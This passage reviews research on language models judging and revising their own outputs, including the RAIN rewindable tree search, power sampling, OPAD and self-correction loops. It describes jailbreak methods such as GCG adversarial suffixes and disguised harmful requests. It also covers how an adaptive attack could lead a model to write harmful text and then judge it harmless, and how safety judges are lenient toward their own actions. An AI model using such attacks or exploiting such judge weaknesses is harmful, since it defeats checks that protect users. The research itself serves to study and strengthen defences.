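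The gaps they measured were much smaller. They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, drawing 128 answers per question and asking the model for one verdict on each. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the smallest models gained little or nothing. Models of around 70 billion parameters gained between 2 and 4 points when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The relative gap tended to grow with pretraining computation. In the Qwen-2 family, it rose from 1.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 14.3% at 72 billion.

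Results also depended on how the model was asked to judge its answers. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points when it filtered its answers by multiple choice at one threshold, but gained 1.7 when it wrote out its reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 10. RAIN relies on multiple choice, so its accuracy figures may understate what the same models could do with a better prompt. Qwen-2 72B gained at most 2.5 points from any one of three formats, but 3.7 when an answer had to pass all three.

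On trivia from the Natural Questions dataset, the gap was close to zero for nearly every model. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering added 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, but this helps only if the model can carry out the check. On 4-by-4 puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing.

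Song and colleagues used base models to avoid the complications of later training, but those complications matter. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models, most of them post-trained, on nine benchmarks. Models gained less from judging their own answers than from having other models judge them. The strongest reasoning families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from self-judgement, possibly because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model is a poor judge or that it has already applied its judgement while writing the answer.

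### Recognising a fact without recalling it

The near-zero result on trivia seems to conflict with more recent work. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught open models from four families invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell true statements of a fact from false ones before they could supply the fact. When training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to supply the fact before they lost the ability to recognise it.

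GPT 5.4, one of the OpenAI models tested, shows the same pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When the question included a proposed score, the model accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. According to the filtering formula, keeping only the answers it accepts would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

That estimate is probably too high for self-critique, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores. A model's own errors are answers that were probable under the model, so it may reject them less often. Another test by Davidson and colleagues suggests this. They asked models whether a particular song held a particular place in the Billboard chart in a given week. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that place a week earlier or later than if it was a random top-ten song. A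 lower rejection rate for a model's own errors would reconcile their results with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia, where each model judged only its own answers.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training. The models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Filtering by such a model's own judgments would therefore fail to remove outdated answers.

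### Judging harm compared with checking a proof

Most measurements of the gap come from mathematics and may not carry over to safety, because harm is in some ways easier to judge than a proof. A reader can often recognise instructions for building a weapon without being able to write them or knowing whether they would work. A proof can look right throughout but fail at one step, so a checker may have to redo much of the reasoning. Even strong models find this difficult with their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of hard mathematics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other models tested.

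Harm is harder to judge because there is no agreed standard to check against. Whether a passage about drug use is acceptable can depend on the country, the company's policy and whether the user is a journalist, while the rules of a proof are the same for every reader. Davidson and colleagues separate factual and computational gaps from what they call aesthetic ones, which have no objective measure of quality. Judgements of harm seem to involve all three, since a judge may need to know whether a dose is dangerous, work out what a piece of code does, and decide how much risk is too much.

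A model may not follow the standard its prompt tells it to judge by. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, altered definitions of safety. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%. Leaving out the definition barely changed accuracy under the standard policy. When the researchers kept the definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the models changed more than twice as many verdicts, so misunderstanding the definitions cannot fully explain the errors.

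Most of these tests involved users' requests, but the results for answers were similar. The results suggest that the human values a model applies in self-critique come only partly from the prompt. Safety training gives a model its developers' meaning of "harmful", and rewording the prompt only partly changes that meaning.

### Recent models as judges of safety

Current models' judgments of whether other models' answers are harmful can closely match people's. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human annotator on 185 answers and reports a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe content, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on 200 answers. GPT-4o-mini matched 93% of the labels and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched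 91%, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 matched only 82%.

Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors were of the more serious kind, accepting an unsafe answer. It accepted 13 of the 112 unsafe answers and rejected only one of the 88 safe ones. If half of a model's answers were unsafe, about one in ten of the answers this judge accepted would be unsafe, despite its 93% agreement. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines how models can be more lenient towards actions attributed to themselves, so results on other models' answers may overstate how accurately a model judges its own.

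There is less evidence on how well models judge the safety of their own answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, tested three open reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 7 to 14 billion parameters and little safety training. Each model answered prompts designed to get around safety rules, then judged whether its answers were safe. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the reference labels. The results below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe answers that the model caught with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct.

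| Model | Random guessing | Original model, on its own answers | After safety finetuning | After reinforcement learning for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 54.7 |
| 8B | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 64.7 |
| 14B | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 73.4 |

Every version judged the original models' answers, so only the original models were judging their own. The 7B model did worse than random guessing, and the other two did only moderately better. Safety training made the models' answers much safer but didn't reliably make the models better judges. Reinforcement learning cut the 8B model's rate of harmful answers on one set of attacks from 48% to 6%, but its score as a judge fell almost to the level of guessing. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models on Claude's critiques of the models' answers, the F1 scores rose to between 86 and 89. Models of this size can therefore learn to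 judge answers, but these models did not have that skill without further training.

Models can appear much more accurate when they judge the request instead of the answer. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, disguised 500 harmful requests and gave them to seven models. Qwen2.5-72B recognised every request as harmful when asked, but resisted only 21% of them when it had to respond. A self-check could therefore help a great deal. But every request in this test was harmful, so a model that called all requests harmful would also have scored 100%. Models can also answer safely without recognising that a request is harmful. In a further test with four kinds of attack, Llama-3.1-8B did so for 15% of the harmful requests.

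## Searching and rewinding while the answer is written

A model that generates text one token at a time can't revise a token it has already written. If its answer to a question about robbery opens with "To rob a bank, you", a harmless ending is already unlikely, and a judge that sees only finished answers can only reject the whole text. RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) has the model score its answer while it is still writing, return to an earlier point and try another continuation.

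### Two loops over a tree

RAIN arranges possible continuations as a tree. The root is the text fixed so far, which at first is just the user's question. Each node below it holds a short run of tokens, which Li and colleagues call a token set, and a path down from the root spells out one possible opening of the answer. RAIN stores four things for each node:

- the probability $p$ that the frozen model gives these tokens after the preceding text
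- a value $v$, the average score of the texts tried so far that begin this way
- a visit count $n$
- an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the text's meaning.

The inner loop explores the tree without committing to anything. Each pass has five steps.

1. Select. Starting at the root, move to the child with the highest selection score, and repeat until reaching a node with no children.
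2. Score. Ask the frozen model whether the text up to that node is harmful, which gives a score from −1 to +1.
3. Update. Average the score into the value of every node on the path, and add to their visit counts. Siblings with a similar meaning get a weaker update.
4. Expand. Sample several continuations from the model and attach them as children.
5. Rewind. Go back to the root, keeping the tree and all its stored numbers.

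The outer loop writes the answer. When the inner loop stops, the outer loop appends the root's most-visited child to the text, makes the longer text the new root and starts another search. It repeats this until the model produces its end marker. RAIN can therefore rewind only over text that has not yet been appended, since appended text is as permanent as in ordinary generation.

The inner loop runs a minimum number of passes, then stops once the value of the most-visited child reaches a threshold or the loop hits a maximum number of passes. If it reaches the maximum, the outer loop appends the most-visited child even if its value is low. RAIN has no standard refusal to fall back on, so if the search finds only harmful continuations, it still adds one of them to the answer.

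The paper is inconsistent about how the next token set is finally chosen. In the pseudocode, the most-visited child is picked, but in the text, each child's share of visits is its probability of being picked. This matters for safety because a harmful branch with a tenth of the visits would never be picked under the first rule but would be picked one time in ten under the second.

### Choosing which branch to try

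The selection score is

$$v + c\,u, \qquad u = p\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum n'}}{1+n},$$

where the sum adds up the visits to the node and all its siblings. The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second favours branches that the model considers probable but the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them, and Li and colleagues used $c = 2$ in every experiment. The rule comes from PUCT, an algorithm best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo.

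Suppose that branch A has a probability of 0.6 and branch B has 0.3. The search tries A first because it is more probable, and the model judges the text harmful. A now has a value of −1 and one visit, while B has a value of 0 and no visits. The selection scores are

$$\text{A: } -1 + 2 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.4, \qquad \text{B: } 0 + 2 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{1} = 0.6.$$

The search therefore tries B next, although the model assigns A twice the probability. If B is also harmful, the scores become about −0.15 for A and −0.58 for B, and the search returns to A to look for a better continuation further down. If instead B and everything below it score +1, the search visits B 13 times before it tries A again. Because good branches collect visits this way, the outer loop can use visit counts to choose among branches.

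If a node's children all have low values and their embeddings show that they are similar in meaning, RAIN samples an additional child. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the question is "How to rob?" and the first candidates, "To rob" and "For robbing", both end up with low values. RAIN then draws a new candidate, "Robbing is", which becomes the opening of the answer and which the model can continue with "illegal".

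### Sharing a score between similar branches

One self-evaluation would normally affect only the nodes on its own path. To get more from it, RAIN also updates siblings whose embeddings are similar enough. Let $s$ be the score and $\sigma$ the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If $\sigma$ exceeds a threshold, the sibling's value and visit count become

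$$v \leftarrow \frac{vn + \gamma\sigma s}{n + \gamma\sigma}, \qquad n \leftarrow n + \gamma\sigma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that Li and colleagues set to 0.2.

Suppose a branch has just scored −1 and an unvisited sibling has a similarity of 0.5 to it. The product $\gamma\sigma$ is 0.1, so the sibling's new value is $(0 + 0.1 \times (-1))/(0 + 0.1) = -1$, and its visit count is 0.1. The sibling receives the full bad score even though it is only half similar. The discount affects how easily later evidence can change that value. If the model then scored the sibling directly at +1, its value would rise to $(-0.1 + 1)/1.1$, or about 0.82. But the low value makes the search less likely to visit the sibling. Li and colleagues may not have intended so strong an effect. In their example, with $\gamma = 1$ and a similarity of 0.5, they give the sibling's new value as −0.5, whereas their formula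 gives −1.

### Results on harmful questions

The main experiment compared RAIN with ordinary sampling from the same frozen model on the HH questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers. RAIN cut the share of harmful answers from 17.8% to 3.0% for LLaMA 30B, but by only about five points for each of the two 7B models. Two still smaller models, GPT-neo 1.3B and 2.7B, did about as well without RAIN as with it. These results fit how well the models judge their own answers, since the 7B models did so only slightly better than chance.

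In one example from the appendix, a user asks how to crash a plane into the Willis Tower. The ordinary answer mentions getting a pilot's licence and planning the route and speed of descent, while RAIN produces a one-sentence refusal. When a user asks for the best way to hack someone's computer, RAIN produces an answer that advises against it and suggests contacting the owner about ways to improve security.

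RAIN's search took little more than four times as long as ordinary generation. Having LLaMA 30B pick the best of 500 finished answers took 500 times as long as ordinary generation, and the output was less safe than RAIN's.

The ten human raters who checked GPT-4's grading of LLaMA-2 13B also saw RAIN's answers, shuffled together with the ordinary ones. They judged 96.6% of RAIN's answers harmless, while GPT-4 judged 98.3% harmless. Both rates were about seven points higher than for ordinary generation. This is good support for the harmlessness result on that model, but the raters did not assess helpfulness.

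### Truthfulness and film reviews

Changing the question in the self-evaluation prompt changes which answers the search favors. For TruthfulQA, a test of factual truthfulness, the model judges whether its own answer is truthful. RAIN raised the share of truthful answers from 69.2% to 74.1% for LLaMA-2-chat 13B, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. Two versions of GPT-3 finetuned for grading evaluated the answers. The share of informative answers barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.6%, so the model didn't become more truthful by saying less.

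In one example, the ordinary answer states that some mammals, such as the platypus, have no backbone, and RAIN's answer corrects this. Another example, about the effects of a circle of salt, is less convincing. The ordinary answer describes protection from negative energies. RAIN's answer rejects the magic but also claims that there is no such thing as a circle of salt.

For film reviews, the model had to continue the opening words of a review so that the result was favourable.

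| Model | Ordinary sampling | RAIN |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| Alpaca 7B | 72.5% | 94.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.4% | 89.1% |

With the same search procedure, LLaMA 7B gained 20 points here but only five on harmful questions. A likely reason is that a small model can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones more easily than it can recognise harm. Li and colleagues did not measure how accurately the models judged reviews, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the search works in small models, but their poor judgement of harm limits their gains on harmful questions.

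### Adversarial suffixes

A harder test used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that appends a suffix of apparently random tokens to a harmful request. The attack changes the suffix step by step, using the model's gradients to make a compliant answer more likely. In the white-box version, the attacker has the target model's weights and builds a separate suffix for each request. In the transfer version, the attacker builds one suffix with Vicuna 7B and 13B, then uses it on many requests and other models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

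| Attack and method | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ordinary generation | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| White-box, RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Transfer, ordinary generation | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Transfer, RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

The fall from 94% to 19% is the largest effect in the paper, but it is weak evidence about base models. Vicuna's developers finetuned it on data from ChatGPT, which was already aligned, so Vicuna may have learned from that data to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

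The attack was also static, meaning the suffixes were built to defeat ordinary generation without accounting for RAIN. Li and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim robustness against adaptive attacks, which target the defence as well. An adaptive attacker would look for a suffix that makes the model write a harmful answer and then judge it harmless. Li and colleagues point out that the attacker can't edit the self-evaluation prompt, but that prompt contains the generated text, so an attacker who can influence the answer can also influence what the model reads when it judges that answer.

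Li and colleagues used the same attack on LLaMA-2-chat 13B to test which parts of RAIN matter. With the full method, 19% of attacks succeeded. They then removed three features cumulatively. The rate rose to 22% without the similarity update, to 25% when RAIN also stopped adding extra children, and to 27% when they also set $c$ to zero, which removes the incentive to explore. Together, the three features lower the rate by eight points, but Li and colleagues don't give the rate for this model without RAIN, so it is unclear how much of the total benefit comes from these features.

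### Time, outside help and helpfulness

RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation on LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times on LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times on LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues found that safer models had less overhead, which makes sense because their text reaches the stopping threshold sooner. Weaker models may therefore have more overhead, but the paper gives no times for them. The ratios compare total time, and a one-sentence refusal can replace a harmful answer of several sentences, so the time per token could be more than four times as long. Every answer requires this extra computation, which Li and colleagues suggest avoiding by finetuning a model on RAIN's output. *STAIR* (2025) later used a self-scored tree search to produce training data similarly.

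The claim that alignment needs no external source of knowledge is too strong even for RAIN, which gets its embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained model. This dependence is small, since removing the similarity update worsened the result in the suffix test by only three points, and RAIN would probably work nearly as well without the encoder. It depends more on the human choice of what to ask the judge.

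The evidence for the claim about helpfulness is weaker. GPT-4 also graded helpfulness on the HH questions, and its grades showed a slight loss for small models and less of a loss for larger ones. RAIN's prompt covers only harm, so a bare refusal can score as well as a careful and useful answer. When the scores are equal, the search favors the useful answer only if the frozen model assigns it a higher probability.

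GPT-4's grades may also have understated the loss of helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) compared a GPT grader with separately trained models for reward and harm. The GPT grader's helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained models, so it tended to treat the two qualities as one. A grader like this could rate an answer as more helpful because it is safer. The experiment did not re-examine RAIN's answers, but it is a reason to want human ratings of helpfulness too.

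One remedy is to ask both whether an answer is helpful and relevant and whether it contains anything harmful, unsafe or dishonest. *Safety Game* (2025) uses these two yes-or-no questions to choose among candidate answers. It also includes a safe fallback answer, which RAIN lacks.

### An independent comparison

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) introduces a competing method and compares it with RAIN and other baselines. The tests used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

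| Model | AdvBench: ordinary / RAIN | SafeRLHF: ordinary / RAIN |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, finetuned | 100% / 95% | 96% / 95% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% / 68% | 85% / 89% |

RAIN made little difference in three of the comparisons and did slightly worse than ordinary generation in the fourth. On HH questions, GPT-4's overall quality scores rose a little, from 5.26 to 5.84 out of 10 for LLaMA and from 7.05 to 7.30 for Mistral. These results agree with Li and colleagues' own finding that RAIN does little for models of this size, but they don't test the main claim, which depends on results from models with at least 30 billion parameters. Li and colleagues have released code for the HH, AdvBench and TruthfulQA experiments, so others could repeat them on larger and newer models.

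The same study suggests that the search might struggle because RAIN has to judge unfinished text. A fragment such as "To rob" may not yet be harmful or harmless. On HH answers with LLaMA 7B, self-evaluation was less accurate on partial text than a trained reward model that scored complete segments of meaning. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* ends these segments where the model's uncertainty about the next token rises, and attributes most of the difference in accuracy to where the text is cut. RAIN might therefore gain from longer token sets that end where a phrase ends.

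*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) instead criticizes tree searches such as RAIN for spreading their effort evenly over the answer. This is only partly true of RAIN, which applies the same minimum and maximum amount of search to every part of the answer but stops its inner loop early when a branch scores well. (The paper also mistakenly lists RAIN among methods that use reward models.) Qi and colleagues found that the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses, so it would make sense to search harder at the beginning.

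### Searching by likelihood

Other work also rewinds, but doesn't have the model judge its own text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) scores each whole answer by the probability the base model gives it. The method aims to sample from the power distribution, which raises each answer's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so that answers that were already probable become more so.

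Sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at a low temperature, a common setting that sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose opening A has one possible continuation, with a total probability of 0.4, and opening B has three, each with a total probability of 0.2. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A is more likely. Low-temperature sampling uses only the probabilities of the openings themselves, where B leads by 0.6 to 0.4, and squaring increases that lead. The power distribution weights each opening by its continuations, much as RAIN does when it averages their scores.

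Computing the power distribution exactly would mean adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du instead use Metropolis-Hastings, a standard sampling algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. If the rewriting uses the model's ordinary probabilities, the algorithm always accepts a more probable version and accepts a less probable one with probability

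$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the value that worked best, the algorithm would accept a rewrite half as probable as the old version one time in eight. In practice, Karan and Du drew the rewrites at a low temperature and adjusted the formula to match. Unlike RAIN, the algorithm can go back to the beginning of the answer at any stage.

They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm they used to train the same models on mathematics problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

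| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and science and beat it on the other two tests. On MATH500, it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and scored 25 points higher, but lowering the temperature alone gained 19 of those points with no extra computation.

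Later tests on newer models were less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with sampling at a fairly low temperature. On MATH-500, power sampling added between 2.4 and 3.5 points for three base models, but the versions trained with reinforcement learning were still about 10 or 11 points ahead. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of the 2024 problems with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 16.7% when it took the most probable token each time. The trained version solved 23.1%. Power sampling also made some long solutions worse. The share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

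As in the Qwen Pilot Team's experiment, a few tokens from the trained model accounted for most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model's top choice of token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions. With these replacements, the base model recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on AIME. Power sampling, which relies on the base model's own probabilities, did not produce these improvements.

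Several groups have made power sampling cheaper:

- Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrite from the points where the model is most uncertain instead of from random ones. This made it up to 12.6 times faster, with the best or equal best accuracy in five of nine settings.
- Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, approximate the power distribution one token at a time, without repeated rewriting. They report results that match or beat GRPO, with less than a tenth of the original method's delay.
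- *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidates in parallel and weights them by how well they fit the target. It matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

These methods help with reasoning because, in the models tested, more probable solutions are more often correct. But probability is a poor guide to whether an answer is harmful. A base model may well give its highest probability to a direct answer to a dangerous question, and an adversarial suffix works by making the harmful answer more probable. Power sampling would then favour that answer. It also has no prompt in which a person can state what to avoid, so it can't replace RAIN's self-evaluation in safety work.

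### Steering without rewinding

*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) presents OPAD, which keeps a written statement of what people want but drops the search. At each position, the frozen model predicts the next token twice, once with a principle $c$ in its prompt and once without. OPAD then strengthens whatever difference the principle made. Leaving out terms that cancel, the new probability of a token $y$ is

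$$p(y) \propto \pi(y \mid c)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose an answer can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". The model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1 without the principle and 0.4 with it. With $\beta = 1$, the weight of "Sorry" is $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ and that of "Sure" is $0.6 \times 0.6/0.9 = 0.4$, so the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.8.

On HH prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compared answers from Vicuna-7B using OPAD with answers from the same model simply prompted with the principle. It preferred OPAD's answer 35.8% of the time and the prompted answer 23.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. OPAD lost to best-of-16 with a trained reward model, by 36.3% to 25.3%. In another comparison with prompting, judged by a Llama-3 model, OPAD led by 22 points for Vicuna-13B but only eight for Vicuna-33B. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained with RLHF,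 it led by three points on HH and 20 points on adopting a particular professional style. OPAD therefore seems most useful when a model understands an instruction but follows it only in part. It can't undo a token that turns out badly, and it can only strengthen a preference the principle has already produced in the model's predictions.

### Backtracking with an outside judge

Other recent methods search or backtrack much as RAIN does but replace its weakest part, the model's judgement of its own text. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) runs a tree search over a strong model's output, using scores from a weaker, aligned model and exploring more widely where the strong model is uncertain. *C-SafeGen* (2026) divides an answer into separate claims and checks each one with a guardrail model, a classifier for unsafe content. It backtracks when the guardrail doesn't score the acceptable categories higher by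 a large enough margin. Raising the required margin makes the output safer but slower to produce. Neither method is self-alignment, since the scores come from another model. Another approach, used in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), trains the model itself to backtrack.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes a method between self-critique and an outside judge. A small, separately trained verifier reads the frozen language model's internal representation of the text so far and makes generation go back when it predicts an error. In an experiment with a model trained on synthetic data, the representations of incorrect strings formed only a few clusters, which suggests that even a simple verifier could learn to spot them. The backtracking was also necessary, since accuracy was much lower when the model had to continue from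 the points where the verifier would have sent it back.

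## Critiquing and revising a finished answer

A model can also write a complete answer, criticise it, and then write a new one with the draft and the critique in its prompt. Its weights don't change, but the longer prompt changes the distribution from which the next answer is sampled. Revision can produce good answers that the model would rarely give at first, but it can also replace a good answer with a bad one.

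### The loop and its settings

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction into a first answer, feedback on it and a refined answer. When one model produces all three without outside information, researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 corrected its answer after misidentifying the error. The host of a party invites 16 friends, expects a quarter of them not to come, and so plans 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent friends and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags and a cost of $18. When the researchers asked it to find problems with this answer, it wrongly identified the 0.75 bags per invited guest as the mistake, although that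 figure came from the question. It then recalculated and reached the right total, $24.

The critique can take different forms, and some versions of the loop skip it and just ask the model to reconsider. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared several forms of critique on questions about social bias. Written critiques worked much better than numerical scores, and written reasoning with a yes-or-no verdict worked best.

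The loop also needs a stopping rule. It can run for a fixed number of rounds or end when the critique finds nothing wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used a single round in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* In their reasoning tests, they prompted the model to report that it found no errors if the answer was sound, and then to keep the original logic when revising. One round with a separate critique takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five. More rounds also give the model more chances to spoil a right answer. When Wang and colleagues supplied correct critiques, the model benefited from up to three rounds, but with its own critiques it got worse after about one. Repeated revision can also raise the model's score for its own answer without improving the answer.

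### Counting fixed and broken answers

Revision changes accuracy in only two ways, by fixing wrong answers and by breaking right ones. If each quantity is a percentage of all questions, then

$$\text{new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} + \text{wrong answers fixed} - \text{right answers broken}.$$

Stav and colleagues report all of these figures for several models. One of their tests was the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 140 of the 400 questions correctly. In revision, it corrected 51 wrong answers and replaced 53 correct answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy went from 35.00% to $35.00 + 12.75 - 13.25 = 34.50\%$. Accuracy fell by only half a point, although revision changed whether the answer was right on about a quarter of the questions.

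Another test was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must assign true or false to each variable in a formula so that every clause is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses one by one. Here Haiku corrected about three-quarters of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong.

| Model and test | First answer | Fixed | Broken | After revision |
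|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.00% | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.50% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.00% | 7.00 | 3.25 | 42.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.00% | 4.00 | 2.93 | 85.07% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.64% | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.59% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.62% | 32.5 | 2.1 | 64.96% |

On BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected about half as many wrong answers as Haiku, but it changed only a quarter as many right answers to wrong ones, so its score rose by nearly four points.

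The balance also depends on how good the model was to begin with. Let $a$ be the old accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The new accuracy is $a + (1-a)c - ab$, so revision helps only if

$$\frac{c}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At 35% accuracy, the ratio on the right is 0.54, and Haiku's ratio was just below that, at 0.52. At 95% accuracy, the ratio on the right is 19, so the model must correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong.

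The errors that strong models still make may also be harder for them to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model made 30 errors on 500 hard school mathematics problems and corrected five of them (17%). GPT-3.5 and a Claude model made about five times as many errors but corrected a share 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. Thirty errors are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show how little a strong model has to gain, since changing five of its 470 right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the improvement.

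If $b$ and $c$ stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach $c/(c+b)$ wherever it started. For Haiku on BBEH that limit is 34%, so further rounds would improve accuracy by almost nothing. In practice the rates change, because the model tends to fix the easiest errors first.

### Why early gains disappeared

By 2023, several papers had reported that models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments without telling the models which answers were right, and accuracy fell. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% after two rounds on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The size of the drop varied with the wording of the review prompt, but no wording improved accuracy.

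Some of the earlier gains came from using the answer key. The experimenters stopped revising as soon as an answer was correct, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% instead of falling. But each question has five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options would have reached about 88% after two rounds.

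Other gains came from a weak first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback stage made clear that it had to use all of them. Huang and colleagues ran this version with GPT-3.5, and revision raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

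Comparisons also have to allow for the extra computation that critique requires. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions. After nine responses in total, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common answer among nine independent attempts, a method called self-consistency, scored 88.2%.

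Kamoi and colleagues applied similar standards to the wider literature up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself in general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. Models could usually improve an answer when the feedback was reliable, so the bottleneck was producing the feedback. Outside sources, such as a program that runs the model's code, could supply reliable feedback. (Test-Time Preference Optimization, a later method, turns the signal from a trained reward model into written critiques.) Finetuning a model to give feedback also worked, though often with more than 100,000 training examples.

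The survey does allow exceptions for answers that are easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the model only has to work out the total to check its answer.

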